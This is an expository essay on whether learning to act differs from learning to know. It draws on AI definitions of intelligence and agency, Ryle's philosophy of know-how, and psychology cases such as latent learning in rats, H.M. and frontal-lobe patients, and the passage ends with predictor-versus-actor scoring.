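# Intelligence and agency: whether learning to act differs from learning to know, and what follows for AI risk

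## What intelligence and agency mean, and three versions of the claim

Intelligence, in the narrow sense, is the ability to acquire knowledge and to reason and predict with it. Agency is the degree to which a system pursues goals by acting on its surroundings. The two occur together so regularly in healthy adults that everyday speech seldom separates them, but engineers can build a machine with a great deal of knowledge and then decide how much to let it act. Some researchers hold that learning to act differs from learning how the world is, that it changes the world more, and that it is the main source of danger from advanced AI. Others reply that the two cannot stay separate for long, because acting well both requires and produces knowledge. The question predates today's chatbots. In *Future Threats*, De Angelis (2019) asked experts from several disciplines whether the threat lay in machines'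 potential for agency rather than in their intelligence.

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text how to produce more of it. Suppose a user asks two language models to move a small company's website to a new server without losing any orders. One writes a correct plan: pause new orders, copy the database, redirect the web address, check, and resume. The other is connected to both servers. It starts the copy, finds that the disk has filled up halfway through, clears some space, starts again, and redirects the address only when the order counts match. Both models may have the same knowledge about servers, and a careful person following the written plan would get the same result. But someone or something still has to carry out the plan and handle problems it didn't mention, such as the full disk.

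People who say that intelligence and agency differ can mean at least three things. The conceptual claim is that they are different properties, so a system can have much of one and little of the other. The learning claim is that training that gives a system knowledge does not by itself give it acting skill, which is the ability to choose and carry out sequences of actions that achieve a given goal. The impact claim is that gains in acting skill change the world more than comparable gains in knowledge.

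Writers often offer evidence for one of these claims as if it supported another. A chatbot that can explain how to move a website but cannot move one supports the conceptual claim. It is little evidence for the learning claim, because the chatbot might succeed at the first attempt if it were connected to the server. A model that is connected and still fails is better evidence for the learning claim, but has no bearing on the impact claim. Booming sales of software agents might support the impact claim, but sales could boom even if skill at acting came automatically with knowledge.

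The claims are easy to confuse, as an exchange from 2023 shows. In *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak (2023) compared language models to forklifts. A weak person driving a forklift can carry more than a champion weightlifter, so strength is best thought of as belonging to the driver and machine together. Barak proposed thinking of intelligence in the same way, so that anyone with aims can use the intelligence of a model that has none of its own. When Barak added that intelligence and agency are "independent", a commenter asked in what sense. The commenter agreed that a system could have much of one and little of the other without contradiction, but thought it false that the two are uncorrelated, because in practice most methods of producing either tend to produce both. The commenter therefore accepted the conceptual claim but disputed something close to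 the learning claim.

### Intelligence as success, intelligence as knowledge

The definition of intelligence determines whether the conceptual claim is an open question, and there are two families of definition. In the wide family, intelligence is success at reaching goals. *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (McCarthy, 2007), an introduction for laymen, calls it "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". The word "computational" excludes muscles and equipment. McCarthy also declined to treat intelligence as a yes-or-no property, because it involves many mechanisms and computers can carry out only some of them.

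Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, turned the same idea into mathematics. They started from ten definitions by psychologists, found in them an individual who interacts with an environment and does well or badly by some goal, and boiled this down to "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". (They had looked widely: *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), a review of such attempts, puts the number of other definitions they examined at more than 70.) In the formal version the agent and its environment take turns. The environment sends an observation together with a reward, a number that indicates how well things are going, and the agent answers with an action. Their measure of intelligence is then

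Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), where the sum runs over every environment μ in a set E.

Here π is the agent's policy, the rule that gives the probability of each next action given everything that has happened so far. An environment μ is a rule of the same kind that gives the probability of each next observation and reward. E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. V(π, μ) is the policy's expected total reward in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a fixed reference computer. Υ (upsilon) is the resulting score.

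The factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simple environments more weight. Each extra bit of description halves the weight, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about a millionth. Legg and Hutter chose this weighting because it rewards agents, on average, for applying Occam's razor, which here means assuming that their environment is simple until they learn otherwise. No algorithm can compute K exactly, so any actual score has to be approximated, but the measure still ranks some systems clearly. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that played championship chess, has a high V in chess, but chess has a small weight and Deep Blue gets almost no reward in other environments. It therefore ranks below a crude program that keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation.

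On this measure the conceptual claim is false by definition, at least in the direction that matters most for AI. Υ depends only on the reward a policy earns, so a system that understood every environment perfectly but did nothing would score the same as one that understood nothing and did nothing. McCarthy's wording is slightly less strict, since a system can have an ability and not use it, but it still rules out a highly intelligent system that is bad at working out how to reach goals.

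Legg and Hutter considered intelligence without any objective but set it aside as "unobservable" and of no practical consequence. They also objected to a 1921 definition that equated intelligence with knowledge and the capacity for it, asking whether a library would then be intelligent. The library objection is a good one, but the point about observability looks weaker today, when anyone can question a language model that has no objective of its own and mark its answers right or wrong. They could respond that answering is also an action and a good mark is a reward. In one of their own examples, a coin-tossing game, the player's only actions are guesses. But one can still ask whether a policy that excels where its actions are guesses will also do well where they change what happens next, which is the learning claim restated in their terms.

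In the narrow family of definitions, intelligence is knowledge and inference. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes it as learning, using memory efficiently, and reasoning from what one knows. This description does not settle whether a system that knows a great deal will pursue goals or be good at achieving them, so it leaves the conceptual claim open.

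AI researchers had drawn a similar distinction long before. McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, called an entity intelligent if it has an adequate model of the world, can use it to answer a wide variety of questions, can get more information when it needs to, and can do what its goals demand within its physical limits. They divided intelligence into two parts. The "epistemological" part represents the world in such a form that solutions follow from the facts, and the "heuristic" part finds the solution and decides what to do. This division does not quite match the one the narrow definition would make, because finding a solution is itself a kind of reasoning. Still, one of their imaginary machines, the "Missouri program", whose motto is "Show me", has knowledge and the means to act but does no planning. A person gives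 it a proof that some action will achieve its goal, and the program checks each step and acts if the proof holds.

### What agency adds

In philosophy, agency is the exercise of a capacity to act, and philosophers who study it examine intentions and how mental states cause behaviour. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026), a paper on the ethics of agents in software engineering, warns that "agentic AI" means something rather different in the industry, namely software that uses tools and works towards goals with some independence. Philosophers use a stricter definition. *Active Inference* (2026), following Donald Davidson, requires an agent's actions to be intentional, rational, and explicable by its beliefs and desires. According to *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025), most disciplines roughly agree that agency is a capacity to act independently and influence one's environment in pursuit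 of goals. They differ over how much intention agency requires, and AI researchers require markedly less than researchers who study human behaviour.

For comparing machines, a definition by components is more useful than a threshold. Bengio and colleagues name three "pillars" of agency, each a matter of degree. Affordances are the actions open to a system and the reach those actions have. Goal-directedness is the tendency to favour some outcomes over others. More exactly, a goal-directed system breaks a symmetry: where nothing else distinguishes two outcomes, it still favours one. Their example is an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories. If its training asks only for accurate probabilities, it has no goal in this sense. If its designers make mistakes about one category count double, it has acquired a preference. The remaining pillar is intelligence, in the narrow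 sense above. (They argue further that a system needs all three before it poses a danger of escaping human control.)

In *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025), Chai and Railton, a computer scientist and a philosopher at the University of Michigan, prefer a longer list. They treat an agent as a point in a seven-dimensional space and decline to rank agents on a single scale. The right-hand column below shows where each of their capacities would fall among the pillars.

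| Capacity in Chai and Railton | What it involves | Nearest pillar in Bengio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | Detecting and representing the environment, one's own state and the behaviours available | Intelligence |
| Goal-directedness | Having or acquiring goals or values, and spending resources on them | Goal-directedness |
| Expectation | Assigning an expected value to each available behaviour | Intelligence and goal-directedness jointly |
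| Decision-making | Selecting and starting a behaviour on that basis | No single one; each pillar describes a kind of choice |
| Planning and self-monitoring | Forming and carrying out sequences of actions over time | Intelligence, since planning counts as reasoning |
| Learning | Noticing when outcomes depart from expectations, and revising them | Intelligence |
| Autonomy | Exercising the other six without outside control | None |

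The lists differ in places. Affordances have no real counterpart among the seven capacities, which include a representation of the available behaviours but not how far those behaviours reach, and no pillar corresponds to autonomy. More importantly, both lists treat knowledge as part of agency, so on either account, teaching a system more about the world can make it more agentic. "Intelligence versus agency" is therefore a poor name for the dispute, because it contrasts a whole with one of its parts. A better question is what a system needs besides knowledge to act well. The two lists suggest that it needs something that favours one outcome over another, a way to turn that preference into a sequence of actions, and actions that reach the world.

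Skill at acting should also be distinguished from agency. A driverless taxi needs skill to get through traffic, even though the passenger chooses the destination. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) concludes from cases like this that AI systems have no agency in any meaningful sense. It argues that people set the systems' purposes from outside, that the systems behave deterministically apart from randomness developers put in, and that talk of agents diverts attention from the firms responsible. Even if all of this were right, it would concern whose goals the systems pursue, and the taxi would still be skilled at reaching its destination. Chai and Railton grant that people supply most of the goals of present AI systems and leave the systems to work out sub-goals and plans, but they see nothing in the idea of agency that requires goals to come from outside.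 On determinism, McCarthy and Hayes had already pointed out that a deterministic program that weighs its alternatives must be able to represent them as things it can do.

Skill at acting also varies in degree, and one can try to measure it. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) proposes using the length of the plan a task requires as a proxy for the complexity of the goal. It also suggests gauging the tasks an AI system completes by the time or number of steps people need for similar ones.

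Autonomy is different again, and the word has at least two meanings. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook, say a system lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge rather than on its own perceptions and learning. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) finds that many later writers build on this definition. Chai and Railton use the word to mean freedom from outside control while the system is running. A script that deletes old files every night with nobody watching is autonomous in the second sense but not the first. A coding assistant that must ask permission before every command may be highly skilled but have almost no autonomy in the second sense. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) scores autonomy and goal-directed behaviour as separate dimensions. The separation is useful in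 practice because a company can quickly make a system more autonomous by switching off the permission requests, without changing how skilled it is at acting.

Another distinction, between learning and performing, applies across all of these. The engineer Eric Drexler, in *Why intelligence isn't a thing*, observes that we call children intelligent for what they can learn and adults for what they can do. A person with anterograde amnesia, who cannot form new memories, may keep great expertise but learn nothing further. People learn and perform at the same time, whereas AI developers usually train a system first and put it to work afterwards. Legg and Hutter had earlier asked whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult, and answered that it depends on how much time one allows for learning. Drexler's distinction is separate from the one between knowing and acting, though the two are easy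 to confuse. One can learn facts or skills, and one can perform by proving a theorem or by moving a website. When a model fails at a practical task today, we learn how well it performs now, but the learning claim depends on how much training it would take to remove the failure.

### Six test cases

Differences between definitions are clearest in awkward examples. The last column of the table gives the score one would expect from the formula for universal intelligence. Only the chess engine's score is based on anything like a calculation; the others are rough judgements.

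| Case | Knowledge and inference | Goal-directedness | Affordances | Score on Legg and Hutter's measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | Exact arithmetic, no learning | None | Digits on a display | Near zero |
| Thermostat | One temperature reading | Disputed | Heating on or off | Near zero |
| Person with locked-in syndrome | Full human range | Full human range | None, or eye movements | High for the mind, low for mind and body together |
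| Ant colony | Spread over many insects | Marked, for instance in the choice of a nest | Foraging, building, migrating, fighting | Low, but well above the thermostat |
| Chess engine | Deep, in chess only | Favours winning over losing | Legal moves | Very low |
| Pre-trained language model | Very broad | None from its training, some from its prompt | Text, until someone connects it to tools | Unclear; it depends on the set-up |

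A calculator draws reliable conclusions but has no goals, so inference can exist without agency. Its domain is so small, though, that it proves little about systems with broad knowledge. A chess engine pursues victory with superhuman skill, but only on a board of 64 squares, which shows that a system can be highly goal-directed and skilled even when it can act only in a tiny domain.

The literature is divided over whether a thermostat is an agent. By the symmetry test it has a trace of goal-directedness, because it acts to bring the room to 20 degrees and not to 15. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) says it is not an agent because it merely reacts, without evaluating alternatives. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) agrees, and requires an agent to select, sequence and revise its behaviour in relation to an aim.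 *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) notes that some approaches in AI do count thermostats as agents, but reserves the word for systems that deliberate with a model of the world. If agency comes in degrees, the disagreement matters little, because anyone who counts the thermostat as an agent will place it very near the bottom of the scale.

Bengio and colleagues use locked-in syndrome, a paralysis that leaves the mind awake, as their example of intelligence with "zero affordances". That fits only the complete form of the condition, since many patients can still spell out words with their eyes and so get other people to act for them. On the three-pillar account, a completely paralysed person has lost agency. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy* maintains that the brain's capacity for agency is undiminished when the body cannot carry out its intentions. The two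 accounts disagree about whether agency depends on a person's situation or only on the person. The same question arises for AI when an engineer connects a model to the internet, which greatly increases its affordances without changing anything inside the model. Judging what a system will do requires taking its situation into account, but its capacity is the better guide to what it could do after the next software update.

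How intelligent ants seem depends on whether the system is the single ant or the colony. In the discussion under Barak's essay, one commenter pointed out that social insects wage war, keep livestock and choose the best of several nest sites through coordination among individuals of very modest intelligence. This looks like much agency with little knowledge, the reverse of the calculator. Another commenter replied that ants are both quite agentic and quite intelligent. Both can be right if one is talking about the ant and the other about the colony. A colony that compares nest sites holds information that no single ant has, so the colony has a fair amount of knowledge as well as impressive agency. Chai and Railton allow that a group made up of agents can itself be an agent.

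The remaining case is a language model that has been trained on text but not yet turned into an assistant. Bengio and colleagues hold that such a model is not goal-directed, because it has learned only to match the distribution of human writing. Developers usually add goal-directedness later, by training the model to follow instructions and to produce answers that people rate highly. But even without that training, the model can serve as an agent of sorts. Someone writes a goal into its input, the model produces what a person with that goal would probably have written next, and software around the model, called scaffolding, carries out the text as an action and feeds back the result. The missing pillars can thus be supplied from outside within minutes, without changing the model. This is the best single case for the narrow version of the conceptual claim, since the model had extensive knowledge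 before anyone gave it a goal. It also suggests that we may be unable to say whether a model is an agent until we know what it is connected to.

### Is agency a property at all?

Some social scientists would go further and say that the question has no answer even then. Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents without Agency*, argue that agency is a social relation. On their account, people treat something as an agent when they hold it answerable for what it does, so agency is not a property that one party has by itself or that can increase from one version of a model to the next. They borrow a scheme from linguistic anthropology that divides agency into flexibility and accountability. Flexibility covers control over one's behaviour, the ability to compose it for a purpose, and the anticipation of how others will react. Accountability covers being open to praise and blame, and having rights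 and duties. When they applied the scheme to six influential definitions of "agent" from the mid-1990s, they found control and composition in all six, but an element of accountability in only one. They also see a motive for leaving accountability out, since a company that has persuaded the public that its model is an agent can let the model take the blame.

The worry about blame is serious however one defines agency. But the relational view is about a different question from the one AI researchers are arguing about. A program's ability to move a website without losing orders does not depend on whether anyone would hold it accountable afterwards. Flexibility, the first side of the scheme, is a fair description of acting skill, and Timaite and Castelle accept that language models with access to tools can directly affect the world outside the conversation. They predicted that 2025 would not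 be "the year of the AI agent" because it would seem absurd to blame such a system or exchange gifts with it. That may well seem absurd, but AI systems can act without such social relations. Chai and Railton, in a paper updated in July 2026, describe systems that already pilot vehicles, make financial trades and regulate industrial processes. The relational view is more convincing about affordances, which do depend on what people connect a system to and permit it to do.

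Another doubt is whether agency is a natural kind, a category that reflects how the world divides up rather than what is convenient for us. There is no sharp line between agents and everything else, and no single quantity that all agents have more or less of. Humans, on whom the idea is modelled, turn out to be bundles of impulses, habits and rules of thumb. On this view, a question about a system's agency is really a set of questions about how it makes decisions and acts on them, much as the philosopher Derek Parfit thought that questions about personal identity are really about other facts. The worry is that people who forget this will assume that a "true" agent maximises a utility function (a single numerical ranking of all outcomes), and that advanced AI is bound to become such an agent.

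The usual argument for that assumption is the money pump, in which someone with inconsistent preferences pays for a series of exchanges that leaves them with what they started with. But the argument assumes that an agent can rank every pair of options. A person who has no ranking between a life in medicine and a life in music does not need one to avoid the trap. They can refuse any exchange that is not a clear improvement.

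This is a sound objection to the picture of the inevitable maximiser, but a weaker one to the concept of agency. Utility maximisation belongs to the theory of rational choice, and Bengio and colleagues, who start from that theory, say themselves that agency is about more than maximising expected utility. Species have blurred edges too, and biologists still use the concept. Chai and Railton more modestly describe agency as a "functional kind", meaning a set of capacities that, when they occur together in one system, let it pursue a goal over time and in varying circumstances. A sponge larva that swims towards light and picks a place on the reef has a few of these capacities, as does a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and starts up when dust collects. A grain of sand drifting in the current might trace the same path as the larva, but we could explain its path without mentioning a goal.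 This account of agency is enough for the conceptual claim, which requires that the components of agency can vary separately. A sceptic who advises us to ask about the components one at a time already accepts that they can.

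## Knowledge and action in people and animals

A split between knowing and acting should be easiest to find in people and animals, because psychologists have spent a century testing what they know and watching what they do. Philosophers have argued about the split for nearly as long.

### Knowing how and knowing that

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle separated knowing that something is the case, such as that Turin is in Italy, from knowing how to do something, such as swim. Ryle was attacking what he called the "intellectualist legend", the view that knowing how is really a kind of knowing that. His best-known argument is a regress. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* reconstructs it, the argument needs three premises:

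1. Whoever does something employs their knowledge of how to do it.
2. Knowing how to do something consists in knowing some proposition. (This is intellectualism, which Ryle assumes in order to refute it.)
3. To employ knowledge of a proposition, one must contemplate the proposition.

Suppose a chess player moves a knight. The first premise implies that she employs her knowledge of how to move it. The second implies that this is knowledge of a proposition, and the third implies that she must contemplate that proposition. But contemplating is also something she does, so she must employ her knowledge of how to contemplate, which is knowledge of another proposition that she must contemplate too, and so on without end. If all three premises were true, she could never move the knight. Since people do move knights, at least one premise is false, and Ryle rejected the second.

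In *Knowing How* (2001), Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson accepted the second premise but attacked the first. Following the philosopher Carl Ginet, they argued that the first premise holds only for intentional actions. A clown who trips on purpose uses knowledge of how to trip, but a clumsy person who trips by accident does not. Contemplating a proposition can also be unintentional. A driver who brakes at a red light uses the knowledge that the light is red without deciding to think about it, so the regress never starts. Ginet had also rejected the third premise, because people leaving a room turn the doorknob without formulating any thought about doorknobs.

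Ryle's defenders can weaken the third premise, so that employing a fact requires only knowing how to employ it. Stanley replies that if employing a fact is an action that needs know-how, then so is employing know-how, and Ryle faces a regress of his own. This seems right. The original argument refutes the idea that every intelligent act follows a separate act of reflection, but it does not show, as Ryle wanted, that skill is something other than knowledge.

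A second regress, which Ryle adapted from Lewis Carroll, is more relevant to the narrow definition of intelligence. In it, a student understands the premises of an argument but cannot see that the conclusion follows. The teacher adds that if the premises are true, then so is the conclusion. The student accepts this too but still fails to draw the conclusion, and adding more truths of the same sort will not help. Ryle concluded that knowing a rule of inference is being able to perform an operation. If so, a system cannot have knowledge and inference without any know-how, but it could know how to reason and not know how to do much else.

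*The Metaphysics of Malfunction* sets out Stanley and Williamson's positive view with a cyclist called Hannah. She knows how to ride a bicycle if and only if there is some way of riding that she knows is a way for her to ride, and she knows this "under a practical mode of presentation". Much of the support for this view comes from grammar. To know where to find an Italian newspaper is to know a proposition that answers a question, and "knows how to ride" has the same form. The requirement of a practical mode of presentation deals with an obvious counterexample, in which a swimming instructor points at a swimmer and truthfully tells a beginner, "That is a way in which you could swim too." The beginner believes this but still can't swim.

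Critics object that the notion of a "practical mode of presentation" is obscure, or that it presupposes the ability it is supposed to explain. Carlotta Pavese has tried to make the notion precise by comparing it to a computer program. A program breaks a task into the smallest operations that a particular system can execute, so anyone who represents a task in this way can perform it.

Ryle came close to stating the learning claim when he wrote that "truths can be imparted, procedures can only be inculcated". The view that know-how is knowledge of facts is also compatible with the claim, because the facts must be grasped under a practical mode of presentation, and being told enough of them may not achieve that. On both views, a beginner has to get into the water to learn to swim. They differ on whether what is learned there is a further kind of knowledge. Pavese's account suggests that the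 learning claim should be strongest where the learner cannot yet perform the basic operations. Someone who can already chop, boil and stir can learn a new dish from a recipe, because they can perform every step, but someone who cannot yet float gets little from a book on swimming. How much practice a learner needs therefore depends on which operations they can already perform, and philosophy cannot settle that for any particular case.

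### Learning without reward, improving without remembering

In the first half of the twentieth century, many psychologists thought that an animal learned a maze by strengthening links between what it sensed and how it responded. According to *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (2013), their favourite comparison was a telephone switchboard, which connects incoming signals to outgoing ones. This view left little room for knowledge that an animal has but does not use.

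Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik tested the idea in 1930 with three groups of hungry rats that ran a maze once a day. One group found food at the end every day and got steadily faster. Another never found food and improved little. The third found no food until day 11. If reward builds the links, these rats should have started to learn that day and improved as gradually as the first group had. Instead, they matched the always-rewarded rats on day 12, according to Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, a textbook summary of the data. *Tell me why*, a review of research on episodic memory, adds that they even ran faster than the always-rewarded rats. They had been learning the layout all along without any reason to show it, which psychologists call latent learning.

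Later work has qualified the result but not overturned it. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* (2026) describes an older comparison of five groups of rats, in which the kind of unrewarded exposure significantly affected how well the animals learned afterwards. Tolman's larger theory, that rats carry a "cognitive map", has less support from one of its critical tests, the sunburst maze. In that experiment, rats that had learned a roundabout route to food found it blocked and had to choose among new paths. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* (2026), a meta-analysis, found that the experiment replicates poorly and offers little evidence that rats take the shortcut.

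Latent learning is good evidence for the conceptual claim, since for ten days the rats had knowledge that their behaviour hardly revealed because they lacked a goal. It is, if anything, evidence against the learning claim. The rats had gained this knowledge without reward, yet they acted on it competently after a single meal. However, they could already run and turn, the only operations the task required, and they had learned the maze by walking through it. Held and Hein's experiment with kittens suggests that an animal carried through the maze might have learned less.

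The patient H.M. is the standard example of the reverse, improving at a task without remembering the practice. A surgeon removed the hippocampus and neighbouring tissue on both sides of his brain to relieve severe epilepsy, and afterwards H.M. could not form new memories of facts or events. The psychologist Brenda Milner asked him to trace the outline of a star while he could see his hand only in a mirror. He improved over three days, although he never remembered having done the task before. Many neuroscientists took this to show that the brain stores skills ("procedural" knowledge) separately from facts ("declarative" knowledge), and some of them cited Ryle.

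Stanley and Krakauer (2013), in *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts*, pointed out that this reading leaves out the instructions H.M. received. Every time he did the task, someone first told him what to do. Other amnesic patients needed the same help. When Shumita Roy and Norman Park gave such patients unfamiliar tools, the patients handled them better from day to day, but only if the experimenters explained each tool again every day. Stanley, a philosopher, and Krakauer, a neurologist, call what improved "motor acuity", meaning smoother and less variable movement. In their view, a skill such as tennis combines acuity with knowledge of which action to choose, and H.M. acquired only the acuity.

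That description fits H.M., but it may understate what people can learn without the hippocampus. *New Learning of Music after Bilateral Medial Temporal Lobe Damage* (Valtonen, Gregory and colleagues, 2014) reports that LSJ, an amateur violist, could still learn new music after encephalitis had almost completely destroyed her hippocampus. Playing a new piece on the viola is much more complex than tracing a star. However, LSJ was a trained musician before her illness, and she played from a score, which showed her what to do next, much as the experimenter's instructions did for H.M.

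The mirror task is also less well understood than its fame suggests. *Implicit Visuomotor Adaptation Remains Limited after Several Days of Training* (2021) points out that when a mirror reverses people's view, their automatic movement corrections at first work against them. It is unclear how H.M. overcame this without conscious strategies. The safest conclusion is that practice can improve how someone performs an action without leaving knowledge they can report, but choosing the action still depends on knowledge from some source.

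### High scores and failed errands

Managing a household or a career is very different from drawing or running a maze, and the evidence about it comes mostly from people with damage to the frontal lobes. The best-known case is EVR, whom Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described in 1985. According to a review by Schneider and Koenigs (2017), he was prudent and responsible at home and at work until he was 35, when an operation for a brain tumour damaged the lower middle part of both frontal lobes. Afterwards he still scored well above average on intelligence tests, but he lost a series of jobs, went bankrupt in an unwise business venture, and could spend hours deciding where to eat.

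EVR is a single patient, and his doctors pieced together his troubles from his life history. Tim Shallice and Paul Burgess produced the same failure under controlled conditions in 1991, using two new tests described in *Fluid intelligence and naturalistic task impairments after focal brain lesions* (Smith, Pinasco and colleagues, 2021). In the six-element test, patients had 15 minutes to divide among six tasks and could switch whenever they liked, subject to a few rules about order and timing. In the multiple-errands test, they had a list of things to do in a street of shops, also with rules to follow. Three patients with frontal damage did very badly on both tests, although they did generally well on conventional tests of planning and mental control. The multiple-errands test requires patients to decide for themselves which task to do and when to start and stop, whereas in a conventional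 test the examiner makes those decisions.

The psychologist John Duncan found a smaller version of the same failure, which he called goal neglect. In the task described in *Binet's Error*, participants watch pairs of letters and digits flash past and are given a few simple instructions, such as to read out only the letters on the right and to change sides at a cue. They often fail to follow the instructions, even though checks confirm that they understand and remember them.

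### How much of the failure is lost intelligence?

Duncan also gave the main reason to doubt that these patients kept their intelligence. Standard IQ tests combine crystallized intelligence, which is what a person has already learned, such as vocabulary, with fluid intelligence, which is the ability to solve new problems. Frontal damage may reduce fluid intelligence but leave crystallized intelligence intact, in which case a patient can have a normal IQ despite being worse at solving new problems.

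Roca, Parr and colleagues, in *Executive function and fluid intelligence after frontal lobe lesions* (2010), tested this with 44 patients. They measured fluid intelligence with puzzles about geometric figures. The patients averaged 91 and healthy people 104, even though the patients' estimated IQ before the damage was nearly the same as the healthy group's, about 110. The researchers then examined whether patients still did worse than healthy people on tests of executive functions, the processes such as planning, switching and inhibition that organise the rest of thinking, after adjusting for fluid intelligence. They gave some of these tests to only 21 of the patients and a new group of healthy people.

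| Test | Patients | Healthy people | Difference after adjusting for fluid intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card sorting by a rule that changes (errors) | 12.9 | 8.0 | Not significant (p = 0.36) |
| Naming words that begin with a given letter (words) | 34.1 | 42.1 | Not significant (p = 0.07) |
| Gambling with good and bad decks (good minus bad choices) | −1.2 | 13.8 | Not significant (p = 0.29) |
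| Hotel task (seconds away from the best division of time) | 585 | 319 | Significant (p < 0.01) |
| Spotting social blunders in stories (out of 20) | 17.5 | 19.1 | Significant (p < 0.01) |

The patients did about as badly at card sorting as other people with the same level of fluid intelligence. In the Hotel task, which is based on Shallice and Burgess's six-element test, people had 15 minutes to try five jobs, such as compiling bills and sorting coins, without time to finish any of them. Many patients stayed too long on one job, and here their fluid intelligence did not explain the problem.

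A non-significant result does not show that there is no difference, especially when the p-value is 0.07. In *The Influence of Fluid Intelligence, Executive Functions and Premorbid Intelligence on Memory* (2018), another group of frontal patients named fewer words than healthy people, and the gap remained clear after the same adjustment (p < 0.001). The premise that frontal damage lowers fluid intelligence is also disputed. *A Meta-Analysis of Relationships between Measures of Wisconsin Card Sorting and Intelligence* (2019) cites a study by Daniel Tranel and colleagues that found no such effect on a test of reasoning with patterns. The Hotel result has held up better. Smith and colleagues gave a shorter version to 32 patients with damage in various parts of the brain, and the patients' time was off by an average of 335 seconds, compared with 158 for healthy people. Adjusting for fluid intelligence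 did not remove the difference.

But Smith and colleagues also found evidence that makes it harder to locate a faculty of acting. They used two other tasks meant to resemble daily life, and patients who did badly on one did not reliably do badly on the others. The worst performers had damage scattered across the brain. They suggest that a complex task combines many interacting processes, and so can go wrong in many ways. If they are right, EVR and the errand-runners may have lost different abilities, and skill at acting is a combination of abilities rather than a single one.

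In healthy people, intelligence and executive functions overlap but are not the same. *Intra- and Inter-individual Variability of Executive Functions* (2019) reports that the two correlate positively, and that very different demanding tasks activate the same network of frontal and parietal regions. The strength of the correlation depends on the function and the test. Naomi Friedman and colleagues found in 2006 that young adults' intelligence was closely related to how well they updated the contents of working memory, but only weakly to how well they suppressed habitual responses or switched between tasks. When Roca and colleagues pooled patients and healthy people, the correlation with fluid intelligence had a magnitude of 0.61 for card sorting and 0.25 for the Hotel task. Squaring these figures shows that fluid intelligence can account for about 37 per cent of the variation in card sorting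 and 6 per cent in the Hotel task.

### From brains to artificial systems

One good case is enough to show that two abilities can separate, and the Hotel results and the three errand-runners together make a reasonable one. They support the conceptual claim for at least one kind of mind. They do not show that the same abilities must separate in an artificial system, because a language model differs from a human brain in structure and history. The brain has several memory systems and many specialised regions, and a tumour or a surgeon can remove one and spare its neighbours.

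Brain damage is also weak evidence that learning to act differs from learning to know. EVR had 35 years to learn facts and habits together before he lost the use of some of them. His case suggests that the finished abilities depend on partly different mechanisms, but it does not show whether he could have acquired one without the other. Tolman's rats and the amnesic patients are more relevant because they were learning during the experiment, but their results support different conclusions. The rats turned knowledge into action almost at once, while the patients needed practice before they could do well what they had just been told to do.

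The correlations from healthy people are no easier to apply to AI models. They describe differences among people who all have similar brains and have been acting since infancy. An employer who sees a high reasoning score can infer a little about how well a candidate would run an office, because the two were somewhat correlated in past candidates. A model trained on text about offices that has never worked in one does not belong to that population, so researchers can't draw the same inference from its score until someone has compared scores with performance in models. They also have to measure any gap between knowing and doing in the models themselves, preferably with tasks in which the model has to choose what to do next and when to stop.

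## What a good predictor must add to become a good actor

A 30 per cent chance of rain does not by itself give a commuter a reason to take an umbrella or to leave it at home. Suppose getting wet would cause the commuter 10 units of annoyance and carrying an umbrella would cause 2. Going without one would then cause 0.3 × 10 = 3 units on average, which is more than 2, so the commuter should carry it. If carrying it would cause 4 units, the commuter should leave it at home, even with the same forecast.

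The forecast needed only a list of options, a value for each outcome and a comparison to become a decision. If every decision were like this one, the learning claim would be false, because a line of arithmetic would turn any good predictor into a good actor. The claim is plausible only because choosing actions from forecasts gets much harder when the actions come in long sequences and change what happens next.

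### Scoring predictions and scoring actions

Developers usually train a predictor with the logarithmic loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. A forecast of a 30 per cent chance of rain has a loss of 1.20 if it rains and 0.36 if it stays dry. Language models learn in the same way by predicting the next word. By contrast, the score for an action is the total reward that follows it. The learner doesn't see the right answer afterwards, and its actions affect the reward, whereas a forecast doesn't affect the weather. Bengio and colleagues rely on this difference in their proposal for a Scientist AI without goals, whose training objective would be independent of interactions with the real world.

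A predictor with a lower loss can be a worse guide to action. Given the costs above, carrying the umbrella is the better choice whenever the chance of rain exceeds 20 per cent. Suppose the true chance is 30 per cent, and one forecaster says 60 per cent while another says 19. The second forecaster is closer to the truth and has the lower average loss, 0.65 against 0.79. But a commuter who trusts that forecast leaves the umbrella at home, at an average cost of 3 instead of 2.

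Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *The Coverage Principle* that something similar can happen with language models. They studied best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N answers and a checker keeps the best. The model needn't predict text well on average for this to work, but it must produce good answers often enough, a property the researchers call coverage. A hundred attempts will probably include a good answer if one in 50 is good, but probably not if only one in 10,000 is. When the researchers trained models on a reasoning task about graphs, the models kept getting better at prediction on average, but their coverage sometimes got worse. Picking the version with the lowest loss could therefore mean picking one that is worse at solving problems.

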